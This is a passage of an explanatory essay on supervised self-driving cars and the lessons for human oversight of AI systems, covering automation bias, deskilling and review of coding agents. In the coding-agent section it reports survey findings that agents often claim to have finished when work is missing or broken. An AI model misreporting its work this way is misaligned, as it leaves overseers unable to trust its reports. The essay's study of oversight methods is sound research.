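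According to Crider (2020), John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said that dozens of employees took part and could take their hands off the wheel. Google would take the car away from anyone who didn't pay attention.

The volunteers liked the system, and one said she now had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But over the following weeks the cameras recorded people neglecting the road. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Another fell asleep at about 55 mph, according to Business Insider. Krafcik called the videos "pretty scary" when he showed them to reporters in 2017. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* dates the filmed tests to 2013 and reports that Google gave up on supervised driving a couple of days after the nap.

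Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 500 metres in 17 seconds. Waymo also doubted that drivers who had just taken over would understand the traffic around them well enough to make the right decision.

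These volunteers had stronger reasons to pay attention than most car owners do, which makes their behaviour worrying. Google's trial is good evidence that instructions, a signed promise and the threat of losing the car aren't enough to keep drivers attentive. But it was a poor test of modern driver monitoring. The accounts describe cameras that let Google check on people, but none mentions an alert when someone looked away, so the trial doesn't show what prompt reminders would have added. In the Volvo test-track experiments, reminders largely removed the longest lapses.

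Google also had less to lose than a carmaker by abandoning supervised driving, because it had no car customers waiting for a highway feature. Waymo says it also wanted to serve people who can't drive, which no supervised system can do.

### Ford and Volvo planned to skip Level 3

Ford reported a similar problem with engineers dozing off while monitoring its self-driving test cars, according to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2017). Ford tried bells, buzzers, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and put a second engineer in each car to watch the first. Ford's head of product development, Raj Nair, said "it's human nature that you start trusting the vehicle more and more".

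Ford then denied that any engineers had fallen asleep (Brzozowski, 2017, *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*). But it agreed that attention was a problem, conceding in its statement that high automation short of full autonomy could give drivers "a false sense of security".

Ford had also tested sensors that tracked drivers' faces and eyes. Nair complained that with these sensors, "the car is actually yelling at you all the time." Mark Fields, the chief executive, doubted that buyers would pay extra for a car they still had to watch. Ford said it would skip Level 3 and build a car for ride-hailing fleets, without a steering wheel or pedals, by 2021. It committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up developing the technology.

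That car never went on sale. Ford closed Argo in October 2022, and its new chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", according to Fortune (2022). On an earnings call transcribed by Equibles (2022), Ford estimated that companies had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 without finding a profitable business model. It planned to concentrate on Level 3 and "Level 2+", the industry's term for more capable Level 2 systems.

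Ford had therefore turned to products that rely on the kind of human backup it had distrusted in 2017. It cited money and timing, not new evidence that people supervise well. BlueCruise also uses the kind of eye tracking that Nair had complained about. Ford allows drivers to look away for five seconds, perhaps partly because a lenient timer makes such a system less irritating, though Ford hasn't said so.

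Håkan Samuelsson, Volvo's chief executive in 2017, had a more specific objection to Level 3. He said research showed that someone doing something else needs two minutes or more to take over, and that no sensor could detect far enough ahead to give them that long. He also thought Level 3 would blur legal responsibility. Volvo promised a system for 2020 that would need no human intervention, and said it would accept responsibility for crashes.

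Volvo missed that date too. It continued to sell Pilot Assist, the hands-on Level 2 system used in the four-week field trial. In 2022 it announced Ride Pilot, an unsupervised highway feature for California, but in 2025 it stopped fitting the lidar, a laser sensor, that the feature was meant to use. Volvo had rejected handing control back to a distracted driver, but it had not rejected supervision. Its test-track experiments, published a year after Samuelsson's remarks, suggest that it should have worried about supervision as well.

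### What Level 3 asks of the driver

Level 3 drivers don't have to watch for failures the system doesn't warn about, a task that vigilance research suggests people do badly. But they do have to take over at short notice, perhaps after half an hour of reading email.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane keeping, requires the car to intensify a request to take over within four seconds if the driver ignores it. The car may not begin bringing itself to a stop until ten seconds after the request began, except after a severe failure, when it can start immediately. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h.

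During the ten seconds a Level 3 driver has to take over, the car must keep driving and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The driver doesn't have to prevent a crash in that time, as a Level 2 driver might. A slow driver is therefore less of a danger than one who responds quickly without understanding the traffic. For example, a driver might grab the wheel after three seconds, ending the car's responsibility, and then steer into a vehicle they hadn't noticed. A longer time limit wouldn't prevent this, because the driver could still take over early.

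Level 3 also needs driver monitoring, but it checks whether the driver is awake, which is much easier to detect than whether they understand the road. Regulation 157 requires the car to confirm that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate movement within the last 30 seconds. In 2017, Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies automation to carmakers, suggested that with 30 seconds' notice a driver could even sleep, though the regulation doesn't allow that.

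If the driver doesn't respond, the car may have to stop in its lane, where others could hit it. This is less dangerous in slow traffic. A car braking hard needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 93 metres from 130 km/h, so the vehicles behind have more time to react at the lower speed. A slower car also doesn't need to see as far ahead.

That helps explain why the first Level 3 products worked mainly in traffic jams. Audi planned one for up to 35 mph but abandoned it in 2020 without activating it for customers. Honda was the first to put Level 3 on the market, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021 with a system that was also designed for congested motorways. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in roadworks, in rain or below 3 °C, according to BMWBlog. The Mercedes-Benz system worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only up to 40 mph in California and Nevada,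 according to WardsAuto.

### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3

BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 option, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Its newer Level 2 option costs €1,450 on the iX3, allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h and responds to traffic lights. Most buyers would get more use from the cheaper system, even though they would have to watch the road. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said demand for Level 3 was too low to make it profitable and that BMW would return to it once a business model was feasible.

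Mercedes-Benz gave similar reasons, telling WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value to customers and the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported the end of the company's Drive Pilot in January 2026. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, before selling any cars with it, because of cost, technical difficulty and weak demand, according to S&P Global's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand*.

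None of these companies said that drivers had failed to take over safely. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that Level 3 is unsafe, though companies that could be held liable would have little reason to publicise such failures. The withdrawals are better evidence that a system drivers don't have to watch constantly is expensive to build, even with narrow operating limits.

Level 3 costs more than Level 2 partly because the car needs backup hardware for failures that a supervising driver would handle in Level 2. WardsAuto reports that raising the new Mercedes system to Level 3 would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. If the power steering fails in a Level 2 car, the driver is there to deal with it, whereas a Level 3 car has to keep itself under control until the driver responds.

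European law also favours Level 2. Regulation 157 now permits Level 3 at up to 130 km/h with automated lane changes, but each country must first write it into national law. S&P Global notes that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. A Level 2 system approved under Regulation 171 can be sold much more widely.

### Where the programmes stand

By December 2026, most large carmakers had chosen supervised driving for now and were extending it beyond highways. *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* (Levin) lists Rivian, Toyota, Hyundai, Stellantis and Nissan among the carmakers developing or buying supervised systems that drive from door to door, like Tesla's.

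| Developer | Late 2026 | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GM | Hands-free Level 2 on mapped roads | Eyes-off highway driving from 2028 |
| Ford | Hands-free Level 2 on mapped highways | Supervised driving from on-ramp to off-ramp in 2027, and eyes-off driving in 2028 |
| Tesla | Level 2 on nearly all roads, plus a robotaxi service | Driving without supervision in more places |
| Mercedes-Benz | Level 3 withdrawn, Level 2 for cities in early access | Level 3 at up to 81 mph, and a Level 4 robotaxi |
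| BMW | Level 3 withdrawn from the 7 Series, hands-free Level 2 | Supervised city driving from 2027 |
| Volkswagen | First Level 3 models, for China only | No wider launch announced |
| Waymo | Level 4 robotaxis | More cities |

Honda's Legend is out of production. Mercedes' early access programme covers selected Californian cities, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, and Mercedes' robotaxi is on trial in Abu Dhabi. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) reported Volkswagen's Level 3 launch. Ford announced its 2028 target in January, according to InsideEVs (2026).

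Some of these plans will slip. GM writes in *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* that eyes-off driving could come "as early as 2028", subject to development and validation. GM has changed course before, closing its robotaxi unit, Cruise, in late 2024 after an incident involving one of its vehicles.

GM also rejects the Level 3 label for its eyes-off system. Sterling Anderson, its chief product officer and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, said in October, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that don't, and that GM intends to move directly from one to the other. Yet earlier reports said a person would still have to drive the off-ramps.

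Those two statements are compatible if the car can handle the situation safely without a driver when nobody responds at the off-ramp. Under SAE International's definitions, that would make it Level 4, even though it usually hands over to a driver. If GM relies on the driver to respond, it will be selling Level 3 under another name. The test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and power, but either design would need these, so they don't show which one GM is building.

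### The crash record without a supervisor

Waymo's decision has produced the best evidence on whether a company can do without a human supervisor. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Per mile, the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The study is peer-reviewed, but its researchers work for Waymo. One of them is Trent Victor, who earlier led the Volvo test-track experiments.

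The benchmark drivers in that study used vehicles of all ages, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit over a modern car with crash avoidance features. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, comes closer. It compares liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's vehicles had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. They had only two injury claims, so the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be nearer two-thirds.

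By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and its published figures still showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. But 127 million miles is less than half the 273 million that a company would need to drive without a death to show that it matches the average US death rate. Both studies also largely avoid the dilution that weakens the insurance claims research on Level 2, and the cars can't hand difficult situations to a person.

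These are larger reductions than Tesla reports for supervised driving, but the two sets of figures come from different roads and use different benchmarks and definitions of a crash. Waymo's results come almost entirely from city streets, because it opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025. Most hands-free Level 2 driving is on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

Waymo also chooses the cities where its cars operate and has mapped those cities in detail. Walford describes robotaxi fleets growing on three continents and a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip, but performance in a few favourable cities doesn't establish how the same cars would handle icy rural roads. Waymo cleans and inspects its sensors, updates every car and can withdraw the whole fleet if it finds a fault, whereas a private owner might drive for weeks with a dirty camera.

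People still help these cars. When a Waymo can't work out what to do, it can ask a remote employee for advice, but the employee doesn't steer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped at dark traffic lights, and Waymo said a surge in requests for confirmation had caused delays. Remote assistance avoids the hardest part of supervising a Level 2 car, because the car asks for help and can wait for the answer. But a waiting car can block a road, and a fleet that depends on assistance needs enough staff for the busiest periods.

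Waymo's record therefore shows that its approach works well where it operates, but not that Ford or GM could have achieved the same by refusing to sell supervised systems. Ford gave up on Level 4 after years of work, and GM closed Cruise.

### More cars sooner, and more data

Supervised driving can reach far more people. Ford's Fathom pickup, due in 2027 from $28,350, will include the hardware for hands-free driving as standard, although using it will cost extra. "Our goal is to bring advanced driving to millions," says Sammy Omari, who runs driver assistance at Ford, in *‘The price is really the point’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ford's customers have already driven more than a billion hands-free miles. GM (2026) reports that its customers passed a billion in April 2026, in nearly 750,000 vehicles.

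A system used for many more miles can prevent more crashes than one that is much safer per mile. Suppose, hypothetically, that people driving by hand have one serious crash per million miles. Driverless cars that cut this rate by 80% would prevent 160 crashes over 200 million miles. Supervised cars that cut it by only 5% would prevent 500 over 10 billion miles, but if they raised it by 5%, they would cause 500 extra. The argument for supervised automation based on its wider use therefore depends on whether it reduces or increases crashes. The insurance studies couldn't detect an effect, and Tesla's figures don't isolate one. Emergency braking can also reach millions of drivers, and it doesn't require them to supervise.

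The other argument is that supervised fleets help companies build cars that won't need supervision. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry using Level 2+ to build up data, revenue and regulatory groundwork for higher levels. GM calls Super Cruise the cornerstone of its plan for eyes-off driving. Tesla has gone furthest with this approach, and its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles by December, according to InsideEVs.

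But Ford has probably learned less from BlueCruise's billion miles than one might expect, because today's system is largely assembled from suppliers' parts. Omari told Levin, in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, that carmakers who build systems this way usually have very limited access to the data, which prevents the systems from learning continuously. Ford designed the second generation itself, partly to fix this.

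Supervised driving also provides an incomplete record of the car's mistakes. Engineers learn that something may have gone wrong when a driver takes over, but no takeover marks a mistake that the driver misses and that has no consequences. These unnoticed mistakes matter most once nobody is supervising the car. Engineers can look for them by replaying recordings through newer software or by simulating what would have happened. But before a company removes the driver, it needs evidence of how the car performs when nobody corrects it, and a low crash rate under supervision can't provide that.

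## What follows for human oversight of other AI systems

Companies also rely on people to catch the mistakes of other AI systems. Developers check code that AI has written, and doctors check what AI has marked on a scan. People who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, approve or reject the agent's proposed actions. The evidence from driving applies to these jobs only to the extent that they share the conditions that make supervising a car hard: serious errors are rare, the driver has little time to respond, often nothing signals the error, and a driver who supervises a lot may get out of practice.

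| | Level 2 car | AI that reads scans | AI that writes code | AI that acts online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often it errs | Serious errors are very rare | Often enough for regular users to notice | Ordinary mistakes are common, dangerous ones rare | Ordinary mistakes are common, dangerous ones rare |
| Time to respond | Often a few seconds | Minutes, or seconds in a live examination | Usually hours or days before release | Unlimited if the agent asks first, otherwise almost none |
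| Warning of an error | Often none | None when the AI misses something | Failed tests reveal some errors | A request for permission shows that an action may be risky, not that it is wrong |
| Loss of practice | Small so far | Disputed | Some developers fear it | Little evidence |

Coding agents make errors far more often than driving automation does. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. People who see errors that often have good reason to keep checking. But agents seldom delete the wrong database, so approving an agent's commands is more like supervising a partly automated car than reviewing its code is.

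The largest difference between supervising a car and overseeing other AI systems is that drivers have only seconds to catch an error, while other overseers may have minutes or hours. Experiments in medicine suggest that many people still fail to catch most of an AI system's errors with that extra time, so a lack of time may not be the main reason drivers fail.

### Wrong suggestions and time to check them

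Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues tested for this by asking radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They showed the radiologists a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. With correct suggestions, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers.

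A mammogram doesn't move, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain these errors. In the earlier crash-rate formula, s (the share of failures the person catches) would be about 0.2 for beginners and less than 0.5 for experts. The readers resemble the Volvo drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

These figures don't show that radiologists would do better without AI. That depends on how often the AI is wrong. The inexperienced readers would be right 77% of the time if the AI were wrong in one case in 20, and 65% of the time if it were wrong in one case in four. Either figure could be higher or lower than their accuracy when reading alone.

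Telling people that a system is unreliable may not help much. The sonographers' review describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' results overall, but its mistakes misled them on hard cases.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, suggests how this happens. Some trainees who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output said it had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it over their own first judgement. Those who kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it mainly cited trust in the AI. AI can therefore make readers more confident in an answer without making them look at the image again.

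Older evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they didn't need. Still, the result suggests that clinicians can correct most of a machine's errors when the evidence is easy to check.

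### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known medical evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out polyps on some days but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

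Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out nearly twice as many of the type of examination the study counted. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the analysis couldn't account for how busy the doctors were.

Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations when they had AI. If AI helps and nothing else had changed, that figure should have been higher than the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already grown worse at working without it. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, and either could have lowered the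 rate without any loss of skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate without AI afterwards was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

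Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. The Polish doctors may also have missed mainly small growths, since they found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, while the Norwegian study counted only larger polyps. The results conflict less than they seem to, because both studies' confidence intervals include a fall of about 20% in the odds of finding something.

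In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals can accept some loss of unaided skill as long as they preserve what doctors need when AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend separately recording each doctor's results with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

Developers supervise coding agents partly by reviewing the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged AI-written changes to open-source software in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approvals of human-written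 changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues consider reflexive approval the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the study didn't measure code quality. The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against improvement in the agents as the main cause. However, people may have learned with experience which tasks to give the agents. Comparing how many bugs later turned up in code approved early on and code approved later would help settle the question.

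An agent also runs commands, installs software and reads files while it works, and these actions can do damage that doesn't show up in the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets such as passwords to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

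Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Most of this difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

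The survey relies on developers' self-reports. Approving without a close look also isn't always careless, because an agent working on a disposable copy of a project can do little harm. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to what a Level 2 driver does.

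### Article 14 and Green's objection

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

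None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which cover fields such as employment, education and migration, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follows on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

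The awareness clause looks like the weakest part of Article 14. The clinicians reading chest X-rays knew their system was unreliable, and some Volvo drivers crashed even though their training had told them to expect to brake. Article 14 sets no detection rate or test, but its requirement for effective oversight could do more if regulators ask providers to show how many errors overseers catch.

The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. As with two pilots who see the same displays, the second person adds less if both have seen the system's answer and assume it is right.

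Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, objects to such rules on a more basic ground. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its mistakes. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds that oversight is also poor because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

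Level 2 driving fits this argument in one respect, because the driver remains responsible for errors that the design makes hard to catch. Green's conclusion about people's abilities may be too sweeping, since clinicians did correct most of the wrong electrocardiogram readings. But the proposed remedy requires agencies to measure how well oversight works, so it doesn't depend on oversight being useless. Such measurement is easier for most AI outputs than for driving.

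### Sampling, undoing and planting errors

Better supervision cannot help after a car has crashed, but a second person can still check a scan or a piece of code the next day. Developers can also test code before anyone uses it.

An organisation can also check a random sample of the outputs its reviewers approve. This works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. Suppose reviewers approve 10,000 outputs, ten of which contain a serious error, and a specialist rechecks a random 500 of the 10,000. The sample has about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. If the specialist finds no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the rate of serious errors, so as many as 60 of the 10,000 could still be seriously wrong.

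Planting errors in an AI system's work directly measures the share that reviewers catch, s. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, s is about 0.8, with a plausible range from 0.67 to 0.89. If the same reviewer has also found 40 real errors of a similar kind, there were probably about 50 in total, and about ten got through. Carmakers can't plant errors in cars that owners are driving on public roads.

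People catch more errors when errors are frequent, so planting errors raises detection but also makes reviewers look better than they would be without the planted errors. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including kinds nobody has anticipated, and someone has to remove any that a reviewer approves. Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures destroy trust matters less for a reviewer, whose distrust mostly slows the work.

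Undoing mistakes has limits too, since a developer can restore yesterday's code but can't take back a leaked password or a sent email. It therefore makes sense for AI systems to request approval only for irreversible actions, especially as frequent requests may teach people to click without reading. In *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how independently coding agents work, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred an agent to check in at key milestones.

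When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should be limited, visible or reversible. Limits on an agent's actions serve the same purpose as a car's operating limits.

### Too much output, and output people can't judge

A driver supervises one car, but a developer may supervise several agents that produce code faster than anyone can read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of ten listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Many were supervising agents while doing other work, the condition under which people grew complacent in Parasuraman's experiments.

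Speed makes this worse when an agent doesn't wait for approval. The agent can take dozens of actions while its supervisor is reading about the first, and a stop button can prevent only later actions.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise an error even when they look straight at it. Almost anyone can see that a stopped truck is dangerous, but 51% of the developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 users worried about subtle bugs passing review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the software. Reviewers who understand the software less will find its next error harder to see, so this loss could build up, unlike most drivers' loss of practice.

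*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents supply material to make their work easier to check. For example, an agent that processes data might add a short note on how it handled missing values. This could help people who can't read the code, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in its note. Displays of what a car had detected didn't clearly help drivers catch its failures, so researchers should test such notes on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

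### An equivalent of driver monitoring

Yu and colleagues suggest monitoring reviewers by rotating them, rechecking the work of anyone with a long run of approvals, and showing each reviewer how their approval rate is changing and how many defects appear later. A long run alone isn't suspicious, because if an agent's work is acceptable 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of approving any 50 changes in a row.

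Measuring how long reviewers take could also mislead. The reviewers in that study took a median of 13.5 hours to respond in the later period, up from 3.9, while writing fewer comments. A monitor that treated slow responses as careful ones would have rated them as improving, though the changes under review were probably just waiting in a queue.

Software could instead record whether reviewers open the changed files and how long they spend on them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. But forcing everyone to open a file might not make them as careful, because people can scroll without reading, much as Autopilot drivers nudged the wheel. Eye tracking is possible in some jobs. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far during colonoscopy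 when AI was on, so a tracker might detect reduced searching.

All of these measure attention, so they would miss a radiologist who studies the image and still accepts a wrong suggestion. Planting errors would catch this, because it tests whether the reviewer finds the problem. It doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error, and it is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody planted.

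Reviewers could also record their own answer before they see the AI's. Comparing the two answers with the truth shows how often the AI corrects a reviewer's wrong answer and how often it leads them to abandon a right one. Breast screening could keep the judgements separate by using the arrangement described in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, where AI replaces one of the two radiologists who read each scan instead of advising a radiologist during the reading. Both arrangements require a person to do the full job unaided, which loses much of the time AI was meant to save. A developer running several agents could realistically do this for only a sample of the work.
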